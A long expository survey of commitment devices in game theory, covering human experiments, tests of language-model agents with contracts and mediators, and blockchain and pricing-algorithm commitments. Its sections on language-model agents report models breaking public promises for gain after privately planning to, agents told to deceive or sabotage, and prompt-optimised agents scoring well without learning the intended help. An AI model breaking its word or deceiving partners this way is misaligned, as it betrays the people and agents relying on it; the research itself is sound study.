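Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can agree on what a good deal would be, but *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) studies a game in which they want different deals. Two firms each choose between a high-return technology and a low-return one, and both lose money to competition if they choose the same one. Their combined payoff is highest when they choose differently, but each would rather have the high-return technology.

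An agreement therefore has to include a payment to the firm that takes the worse option. Suppose the high-return firm earns 5, the low-return firm earns 2, and the high-return firm pays 0.4 to arrange the deal. A transfer of 1.3 leaves both with 3.3. If the low-return firm arranges the deal instead, the transfer has to be 1.7 to leave them equal. Ogbo and colleagues find that how well commitment works depends strongly on how the deal divides the gains and how severe the competition is. Fake committers are less of a threat here, because a firm that breaks the agreement by switching to the other firm's technology only creates competition for itself.

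With more than two firms, the market can support a certain number of firms using the high-return technology. Proposers suggest the best way to divide the group between the technologies, with transfers that give every member the same payoff. If any firm refuses, all the proposers choose the high-return technology. Agreements matter most when the group needs a mixture of technologies, because there is little to coordinate if the market can absorb high-return products from every firm.

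*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a version of the arrangement run by a third party that charges a fee for joining. A firm can now cheat in a new way: it joins but sticks with its preferred technology, accepts compensation if that is the low-return one, and refuses to pay if it is the high-return one.

### Do people respond to a noisy commitment?

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's argument that slight noise removes the leader's advantage. In their experiment, 142 students in Berlin played a game with the same incentives as the Up-and-Down game above, with each point worth 1.60 German marks. The leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope.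 Players kept their roles but never met the same opponent twice.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders | Played Down in first round | Played Down in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium predicts that leaders will play Up and followers will ignore the signal and play Left. Under 10% noise, many leaders began with Up, but most had switched to Down by the end. Followers who received a signal of Down played Left only 16 times out of 212. They mostly believed the signal, and leaders learned to exploit this.

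The results are close to van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, in which leaders play Down 99% of the time under 1% noise and 90% of the time under 10% noise. But with only 11 leaders in the longest session, many other rates would also fit the data.

People departed from the theory even without noise. Leaders whose choice was fully visible played Down in only 77% of games, although Down would have earned them more against a payoff-maximising follower. Huck and Müller suggest boredom or a vague concern for fairness as an explanation. Followers who saw Down for certain played Left about 10% of the time, giving up 1.60 marks to make the leader lose 3.20.

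### When looking costs money

If followers have to pay to see the leader's move, the leader's advantage can again disappear in theory. Morgan and Várdy tested this in a 2004 experiment, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (2014). They report that leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive.

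Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument helps explain this result. The pessimistic prediction assumes that followers are certain what the leader will do, but real followers rarely are. If leaders play Down 77% of the time, as Huck and Müller's did without noise, a follower who doesn't look should play Right and will be wrong in 23% of games. Each mistake costs 1.60 marks, so looking is worth up to about 0.37 marks. The leader's advantage can survive a small fee for looking because leaders are somewhat unpredictable.

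Chance can preserve the value of commitment when observation is costly. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) distinguishes between seeing a rival's effort and seeing its result. A long jumper can predict how hard a rational rival will try, but not how far the rival will jump. If looking reveals the distance, it is worth a small fee and commitment keeps its full value, but if it reveals only the effort, commitment is worth nothing because nobody pays to see what they can already predict.

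### Followers who resent the leader

Huck and Müller's players had two actions each. Leaders do worse in larger games where two firms choose how much to produce, according to *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010), a survey of such experiments. In one experiment with 134 students, the leader should in theory have produced 12 units and the follower 6, earning profits of 72 and 36. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have earned 64. When students met a new partner each round, leaders mostly produced less than 12 and followers typically produced more than 6.

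The predictions were much better when firms set prices instead. In an experiment with 120 students, median prices in the last five rounds matched the leader-follower equilibrium when partners changed every round. The difference may be due to how leading affects the follower. In the price game, both firms gain when one leads, and the follower gains more (68 against the leader's 58, compared with 53 each if they choose simultaneously). In the quantity game, leading raises the leader's payoff by 8 but lowers the follower's by 28, which gives the follower a reason to retaliate.

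Hildenbrand also describes experiments that resemble the race to commit. Seventy students could either choose their output early or wait to see what the other player had chosen. In theory one player commits and the other waits, but this rarely happened, and it did not become more common with practice. The students failed to coordinate in about a quarter of rounds. They most often produced the amounts predicted for firms that choose at the same time.

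Commitment can also make bargaining more efficient. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026) builds on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. When players could commit beforehand, they lost almost none of the money in late rounds, while players of the ordinary game still lost a significant amount. Reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity could explain the results, so fairness seems to have supported the commitment here.

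### Pledges of different strengths

In a public goods game, a pledge is a member's statement to the group of how much they intend to contribute. Chen and Komorita's 1994 experiment let members make pledges before their actual decisions and varied how binding the pledges were. According to Ogbo and colleagues, pledging increased cooperation, but how much depended on the degree of commitment. They also cite Cherry and McEvoy's 2013 experiment as part of the evidence that commitments need sufficient enforcement and benefits that justify the cost of arranging them.

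A non-binding pledge is cheap talk and should not change the contributions of players who care only about their own payoffs. But many people have other motives. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* reviews evidence that most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and defect if others defect. Two such people are in effect playing a coordination game, where talk can help. The review interprets this behaviour as an evolved ability to commit to not defecting, while others see it as a habit carried over from repeated dealings. Either way, a non-binding pledge works because of what people already want to do, so its success with students gives little reason to expect it to work on agents trained only on their own payoffs. An enforced pledge depends less on such motives.

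### Imitators, students and trained agents

In Han and colleagues' model, players copy whole strategies, so copying a free-rider means both accepting deals and keeping them. A reinforcement learner has to learn these two behaviours separately, and Hughes and colleagues' agents stopped signing contracts with penalties before they had learned to honour them. The imitation model can therefore show that honest commitment would spread once some players practise it, but not that a learner would discover it by trial and error. Training independent learners in the same game, with the same arrangement cost and compensation, would show how much this difference matters.

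Most trained agents also never see how much other strategies earn, so they can't copy the more successful ones. The evolutionary model fits better when people replace unsuccessful agents with successful ones, as in experiments on selection among language models.

The students' behaviour is poor evidence that commitments would survive noise among trained agents, which get far more experience. In the sessions with 1% noise, the urn produced one wrong signal in 100 games. At the same rate, a million training games would produce about 10,000. If leaders almost always play Down, followers could learn to ignore the signal, and the leader would then lose the advantage of committing, as Bagwell predicted. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that when Oechssler and Schlag analysed Bagwell's example in 2000, almost all the evolutionary and learning rules they considered led to the outcome without a leader's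 advantage.

Differences in motive can also bias the human experiments, in either direction, as evidence about trained agents. A follower trained only to maximise its own profit has no reason to punish a greedy leader, so a leader could probably take more from it than the quantity experiments suggest. It also has no reason to honour an unenforced pledge, so it would probably cooperate less than people did in experiments with weak pledges.

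## Tests of language-model agents

These tests use large language models that are already trained. Researchers describe a game and a commitment device to a model in words, usually tell it to maximise its own points, and record its choices. The model's weights stay fixed, so the tests mostly measure how well it reasons about a device, and seldom whether it can learn to use one. Training data also contains a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so success in that game is weaker evidence of reasoning than success in an unfamiliar one.

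Language models make it easier to compare commitment devices, because the same model can read the rules of a contract or a mediator. A designer has to build a MARL agent around one device, for example by giving it a separate output for contract offers, so it is hard to say what the same agent would do with a mediator.

In an early test with GPT-4, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024, *Get It Cooperating*) used Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts for three games and let the agents choose the size of the payment. Contracts tripled the total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma and raised it by 40% in a public goods game, where everyone contributed fully in 80% of runs. In one run, an agent rejected the contracts and kept its money, and the others then copied it. In Harvest, the total reward rose by a third and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13, although these averages come from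 only five runs each.

The agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. Haupt and colleagues' theorem implies that richer sets of contracts lead to better outcomes, but it applies to equilibrium play, and GPT-4 seems to have been unable to handle the extra choices.

### Comparing mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all from late 2025, along with the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. Every model played every other in four games:

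- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player's cooperation pays off only if the other cooperates too;
- the Traveller's Dilemma, in which each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the players voted to choose one, and each then decided whether to use it.

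The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection among the models.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
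| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a commitment device, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often. All four arrangements have fully cooperative equilibria, so the differences between them come from how well the models found and used cooperative strategies.

The differences between models were just as large. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58 because they often failed to delegate, while the other four models averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is possible because contracts move payoffs between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice to partners that defected.

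Reputation worked poorly, and the models' behaviour under it does not look like equilibrium reasoning. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a player then has less reason to protect its reputation.

### Selection among models

In the simulated selection, all six models start equally common, and those with above-average payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. No model changes its behaviour, so average payoffs rise because models that use the device badly disappear, as they would if customers switched to more successful products. The near-perfect scores therefore show that some of the models cooperate almost perfectly with each other under these devices, but not that any model learned to cooperate.

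Selection can also reverse early rankings. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common, but finished second from last after selection. Without a commitment device, selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered every model's payoff.

### How good the proposed devices were

The MARL agents with reward-transfer contracts chose only the size of a payment, but the language models tested by Tewolde and colleagues had to write the terms themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators the models proposed made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate to the mediator. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games.

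Contracts had to set payments that made cooperation worthwhile. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and 81% did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeding 83% of the time and the other models between 50% and 67%.

In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A group needs only one good proposal, so voting made up for many bad ones, but a weak model may do well only because a stronger model wrote the contract.

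Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models only three times, so a result for one pair in one game is unreliable. The averages are based on more than 50,000 decisions, but they depend on the choice of games and models. The reported margins were ±0.04 for contracts, ±0.08 for mediation and ±0.14 for repetition, so the order of mediation and repetition is uncertain.

### Promises that nothing enforces

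Language models can also make promises without a commitment device. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises for their own gain in games played once. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models over ten rounds. Each model privately stated a plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. In the settings with the most deception, when models broke an announcement, they had already privately planned to do so more than 90% of the time.

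The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so experience did not correct the misunderstanding.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares such promises with enforced contracts in a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Each player has two green chips for the start and goal squares, but one player's other chips are all red and the other's are all blue. Players score only if they reach the goal, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over.

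Players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. The six models, mostly from 2025, broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were probably not deliberate, because the figure includes cases where a player had run out of the right chips.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before moving. In the coded version, a judge model turned their agreement into a list of squares that each would pay for, and both had to accept the list. The game then made the payments automatically, and a player who lacked a chip they had promised scored zero. The natural-language version had no list, so the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

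On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract, although the game enforced the agreed payments under both kinds of contract.

Natural-language and coded contracts both covered an average of about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to make further deals during play. Players with coded contracts accepted 1.4 such deals per game, while those with natural-language contracts accepted only 0.7. Players with natural-language contracts cited the existing contract in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts.

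Wyse and colleagues conclude that natural-language contracts made the models rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. The format may have contributed, because a player can spot missing squares more easily in a list than in a conversation. A contract that covers only part of what the players need can be worse than none if it stops them from negotiating the rest.

On unequal boards, only one of the two players could reach the goal alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. If the weaker player needs just one chip, giving it away lowers the stronger player's best score from 70 to 65, while the weaker player's score can rise from 0 to 75. Any transfer of between 5 and 75 points in return would leave both better off.

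But coded contracts assigned squares rather than points. The stronger player's own route used only its own colour, so it could gain from the contract only by finding a new route through squares that the other player would pay for. The models rarely seem to have done this. In 49% of cases on these boards, they assigned each player the same number of squares. When the contracts instead transferred up to 20 points for reaching the goal, the terms were often lopsided, and in 39% of cases on unequal boards only one player was to receive any points.

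These results come from one run per board, except for GPT-4.1, which had five. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a strong model would write contracts that exploit a weaker one.

### A marketplace where contracts did worse than talk

A player in *CoopEval* needed only one contract per game, but agents in a market may need a new one for every trade. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated such a market with 18 agents, all running the older model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. Either side of a trade could gain by taking the other's goods and delivering nothing.

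The simulation ran for 200 rounds. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated. They compared eight arrangements, all of which let agents talk.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before any cheats | All 200 rounds | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk and mediation | 359 | 1,556 | 8,330 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 | 12,563 |
| Talk and contracts | 271 | 1,130 | 2,717 |

The middle columns show the honest agents' average total payoff. These agents earned more on average with mediation even before any cheats arrived. Delegating a trade took one step and cost nothing, and if both sides delegated, neither could cheat. The agents used the mediator for 58% of trades.

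Contracts required an offer, a signature and later delivery, with a penalty of 6 for a breach. The agents rejected or ignored about 30% of the offers. Of the contracts that came due, they breached 21%, even though the penalty was twice the value of a unit. Ng and Shen argue that honest agents gained little from contracts they would have kept anyway, and that breaches made agents less willing to sign again.

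They also attribute the loss to the low number of trades, but this cannot explain much of it. With contracts, the number of trades fell by 78%, while the honest agents' payoff fell by only 7%. Trades under contract must have been larger, or the count must have omitted some deliveries.

In a later part of the study, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the mediated market, and rewrote the instructions five times to make the attacks stronger. The final version reduced the honest agents' payoff by 13%, but the original version raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the inept saboteurs helped by giving others more chances to trade. But they ran each arrangement only once, so chance could also produce swings of this size. The 7% gap between contracts and talk is smaller than either swing, which makes it weaker evidence of a real difference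 than mediation's 29% lead over talk.

### Newer models in simulated bank runs

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) reports the most recent tests, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and four models from Chinese developers. In the main game, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. Depositors who stay to the end get 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, while those who withdraw get 1. The bank fails once depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units.

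Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a depositor does best by staying if enough others stay. A commitment helps by reassuring the other depositors. Fu and colleagues also tested a scenario in which lenders can refuse to renew a borrower's loans, and another in which a crowdfunding project needs 14 of 15 backers.

The study compared three voluntary commitment devices. A bank could pay depositors who promised to stay, ask them for unpaid promises that they could withdraw with one round's notice, or let them form their own coalition. The borrower and the project's founder had similar options. The environment enforced every active commitment. The table shows how many of 35 runs (five for each of the seven models) succeeded.

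| Device | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everyone | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid commitments | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Paying for commitments helped less than the other devices in the first two games. Promised payments counted as debts, so each promise brought the bank or borrower that made it closer to insolvency, and the agents made few offers.

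The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With Claude Sonnet 5, coalitions raised the bank's survival from none of the five runs to all five. Even with coalitions, the bank still failed in every run with GPT-5.6 Terra and survived only once with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the DeepSeek model, the bank survived every run without any device, but the borrower defaulted in every run until the lenders could form coalitions. Each combination was run only five times, so smaller differences than these mean little.

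Fu and colleagues attribute success to early commitment. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds in the first three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. But agents less inclined to panic may also commit sooner, so the comparison doesn't prove that early commitment caused the difference. The commitment devices also gave agents more recent information than they otherwise had.

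The simulation's method makes the bank fragile. Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation uses it to draw the action at random. If all 15 reported just 7% in every round, they would withdraw an average of 8.7 units over 12 rounds, enough to make the bank fail. The depositors did not know how many rounds there were, so a model could easily have treated 7% as cautious. Depositors without a commitment device often reported much higher probabilities, with averages rising towards 53%. But part of a commitment's benefit in this game comes from replacing a small repeated risk with zero.

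### Agents that read each other's strategies

A language model can write a short program to play for it, and other models can read that program more easily than the model's weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was meaningless. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness.

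Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play ten-round matches. Each program received the opponent's code as input. After every match, the agents could read their opponent's code and write a new program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

The programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents switched to simple strategies such as tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, with little need for code inspection. Submitting a program still binds an agent for all ten rounds.

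In simulated selection, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their payoff took over. Being able to read the other side's code did not ensure that honest agents prevailed. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that formal programs cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they had more information about each other.

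Strategies can also be written in plain language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), one player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, after reading a document that describes how the other player would decide in the same position. Glass wrote nine such documents, and Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how a player following each one would decide when paired with each of the others.

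The document that said to always keep everything received a share only from the one that said to always share. Under Glass's payoffs, receiving a share added about five times as much as giving one subtracted, so conditional cooperators did best. One document said to share only with documents that would share back. When it was paired with a copy of itself, the text allowed both sharing and keeping, and the model chose sharing. A formal program would need something like Löb's theorem or occasional unconditional cooperation to reach the same result.

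Plain-language strategies also work despite differences in wording that would cause a text-comparing program to fail, but a judge may misread them. The experiment measures how a model interprets commitments that a person wrote, not which commitments it would make. The judge also applied each published strategy as written, so no player could follow a different one.

### Training language models to cooperate

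None of these experiments trained a language model's weights with a commitment device. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose reinforcement learning as a next step for program-writing agents, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing fine-tuned models. For now, the MARL experiments remain the main evidence on what agents learn when trained with a device.

An experiment without a commitment device shows one way such training could mislead. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, each of two agents chooses from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and it must pay to do so before it can post a warning. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' instructions to raise their scores. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents paying to help fell from 51% to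 0.3%.

During this training, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without a warning and did not learn to help each other. When Malenfant removed this correlation, their success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Agents trained with contracts could likewise earn high rewards by learning one profitable action and ignoring the terms. An experimenter could detect this by offering contracts that reward different actions and checking whether the agents' behaviour changes accordingly.

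## Commitment devices in real use

In nearly all the experiments above, commitments held because the researchers had programmed the environment to enforce them. An agent that deals with strangers has to rely on devices that already exist, such as programs on a blockchain, secure chips, automatic pricing software and the courts.

### A deposit held by a program

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, adding entries in batches called blocks. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Anyone can read the program, and normally not even its author can change it once it is running, so it can replace the trusted third party who holds a deposit.

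*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a contract that Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed for selling digital files. Suppose the price is 10, the file is worth 15 to the buyer, and each side deposits 4.

1. The seller publishes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and deposits 4.
2. The buyer pays in 14, which covers the price and the deposit.
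3. The seller sends a file to the contract.
4. If the buyer accepts the file, the contract returns 4 to the buyer and pays the seller 14.
5. If the buyer rejects it, the contract computes the file's hash. If this matches the published one, the seller gets 14 and the buyer gets nothing back. Otherwise the buyer gets 14 and the seller loses the deposit.

A buyer who receives the wrong file will reject it and recover everything, so a seller who sends the wrong file loses 4 instead of earning 10. A buyer who rejects the right file loses 4. Both sides therefore do best by keeping their promises, even without a court to enforce them.

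### What the program cannot see

This contract works because the item sold is a file, and a program on a blockchain can check data but can't detect whether a parcel has arrived. Even for a file, a matching hash shows only that the seller delivered the file it had hashed, which may not be what the buyer expected.

Schwartzbach's design for other goods relies on an oracle, an outside source that reports to the contract what happened. The buyer pays the price into the contract and can reject the delivery by adding a deposit. The seller then either gives up the payment or adds a deposit too. If the seller adds a deposit, the oracle decides who was honest, and the winner gets the price and its own deposit back.

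Suppose the price and the deposits are all 10, and the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. A seller who shipped nothing but contests the rejection gains 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 8. Giving up costs nothing, so the seller gives up. A buyer who falsely rejects a delivery pays 18 on average if the seller contests, instead of the price of 10. The oracle rarely has to act, but if it were wrong half the time, the threat of using it would deter neither of them.

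Sun and colleagues expect the same weakness in any system where agents report facts to a contract or mediator, because a perfectly enforced commitment can still be carried out on false inputs. In the training environments, by contrast, contracts used the true state of the simulated world.

A smart contract also runs its code as written, which may differ from what its programmers intended. In June 2016 an attacker exploited such a difference to take about $60 million in cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The Ethereum community changed the blockchain's software to reverse the loss, and those who objected continued with the old version. The episode showed that a contract is irrevocable only as long as enough of the people running the blockchain want it to be.

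### Reordering transactions for profit

Transactions wait in public until a block producer, the participant who assembles the next block, includes them. The producer chooses which transactions to include and in what order. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains how others can profit from this on automated currency exchanges. A user who offers a trade states the worst rate they will accept, because the rate may change while the trade waits.

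Suppose a token costs 100 and a user places an order to buy it for up to 103. A trading program that sees the order can first buy enough tokens to raise the user's price to 103, then sell them at the higher price. The user's limit is a commitment that everyone can see before acting, so traders know how much they can take from the user. The profit available from inserting and reordering transactions is called maximal extractable value.

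Sun and colleagues describe the block producer as a mediator with its own interests. It can see the other agents' transactions, simulate the outcomes of different transaction orders, and add transactions for its own benefit. A blockchain's rules let the producer choose the order, whereas Tennenholtz's mediator only had to follow a published rule.

Competition between producers limits what each can charge. If waiting for the next block costs a user 5% of a trade's value, the first producer can charge only about 5% before the user prefers to wait. Landis and Schwartzbach show that smart contracts could remove this limit. The first producer would commit to undercutting any later producer that had not committed to charging more. Later producers would earn nothing by competing, so they would lose nothing by complying, and the first could then take almost all of the trade's value. Landis and Schwartzbach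 believe this attack is not feasible on current blockchains, partly because contracts can use only a limited set of instructions.

### Committing ahead of the others

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to rule out some of their own later moves. If only one player has a contract, that player becomes a Stackelberg leader. If both have one, the first player's contract can also respond to the second player's, which lets the first player threaten the second into adopting a particular contract.

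The file sale is vulnerable to such a threat. The seller can commit to sending the right file only if the buyer has deployed a contract that will reject it, and to sending the wrong file otherwise. A buyer who complies gets the right file, worth 15, but pays 10 and loses the deposit of 4, which leaves a gain of 1. A buyer who refuses gets the wrong file, rejects it and ends with 0, so the buyer complies.

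The seller earns 10 with or without the attack. The result depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that a player indifferent between two outcomes picks the one worse for the other side. A deposit above 5 would also prevent the attack here, but in the full version of the contract, the seller has another option that makes the threat work whatever the deposit. Schwartzbach's contract with the oracle resists such attacks whichever side commits first.

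Designers can check this property quickly for two-player games in which each player sees the other's moves, but no fast method is known for games in general. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) prove in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* that a game that resists these attacks when every player can commit also resists them when only some can. Designers therefore need to check only the case where everyone can commit.

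*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack on auctions that benefits the first player. In an example based on the paper, three users want the two remaining places in a block. A place is worth 6 to the first user, 8 to the second and 10 to the third. The two highest bidders get the places and pay what they bid. Normally the second and third users each bid just over 6 and gain about 2 and 4, respectively.

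Suppose the third user commits first, promising to bid almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and just over 6 if they do not. If they comply, the third user gets a place almost free, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second. That chance is worth 3 to the first user, who would otherwise get nothing, and 4 to the second, who would otherwise gain 2. Both therefore comply, so the block producer loses nearly all of its 12 in revenue.

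The attack works only if the users' valuations are fairly close together, since a user with a very high valuation would rather pay for a guaranteed place. The leader can win over a few such users by promising them free places too. The analysis assumes that users know each other's valuations and can run contracts at negligible cost. It proves what contracts could do but offers no evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

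The order in which contracts take effect depends on the blockchain, and Landis and Schwartzbach treat it as random. A block producer that can profit from ordering transactions could presumably sell the first position. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to be the leader, for example by flooding a network so that a mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. Speed and network access would decide the winner of such a commitment race.

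### Proving which program is running

An agent that commits by publishing its code has to show that it is running that code. Trusted execution environments, the secure hardware discussed earlier, can do this through remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. Anyone can compare this hash with that of the published code and check that the signature comes from genuine hardware. Schlegel and Sun report that on Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection reduces performance by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for language models.

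Attestation gives the other player almost everything they need when the program is short, like Tennenholtz's, because they can read the code to see what it will do. If the program is a neural network, they can identify its weights but still not know how it will behave in a new situation.

Attestation also cannot show that the program's inputs are true, that its owner will keep the machine running, or that the owner has no other agent working against the agreement. The hardware leaks mentioned earlier would defeat a commitment to forget, because deleting the original does not remove a copy that has already leaked.

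Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular computation produced a given output, without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs could handle models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them run 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems therefore monitored agents and penalised breaches instead. This works badly when a rare breach can bring a very large gain, and Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss that arose this way.

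### Pricing software as a commitment

Many online sellers already use a simpler device, software that checks rivals' prices and adjusts the seller's according to a rule. The software changes prices much more often than anyone revises the rule, so the seller is committed to the rule between revisions.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example in which two retailers would each charge $15 under ordinary competition. One then installs a rule that almost immediately resets its price to $3 below the other's. If the slower retailer cuts its price, it attracts few customers because its rival's price falls too. Raising the price also loses fewer customers than before, since the rival's price rises with it. The slower retailer might therefore charge $20, which makes the faster one charge $17. Both prices are above $15, even though the faster retailer appears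 to be competing aggressively.

Two such rules can also be incompatible, like the advertisements of the two shops that promised to undercut each other. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

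### Evidence from online retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. Their 3.6 million observations show large differences in how often the retailers could change prices. Like the study, the table identifies the retailers only by letter.

| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price of the same product, compared with A |
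|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | - |
| B | Within an hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers, A and B, also reacted to the slowest, D and E. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 0.77 more times than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. B changed its price 0.32 more times, an increase of 34%. The reactions to E were similar.

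A common cause, such as a change in the manufacturer's price, could lead several retailers to change their prices at about the same time. Brown and MacKay point out that the faster retailers would then usually move first, but they found no extra changes by A and B in the two days before D's. They also compared price changes before and after D's update for the same product in the same week. These checks make a common cause less likely but do not rule it out. For example, a manufacturer's promotion that began on a Sunday, when D and E updated their prices, could produce the same pattern. The regression also counts increases and cuts alike, so it does not show that A and B were undercutting D.

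The price gaps are weaker evidence that speed affects prices. Brown and MacKay compared prices for identical products at the same time, but the retailers may also differ in costs, delivery services and customer loyalty. Five retailers are too few to separate these differences from the effect of speed.

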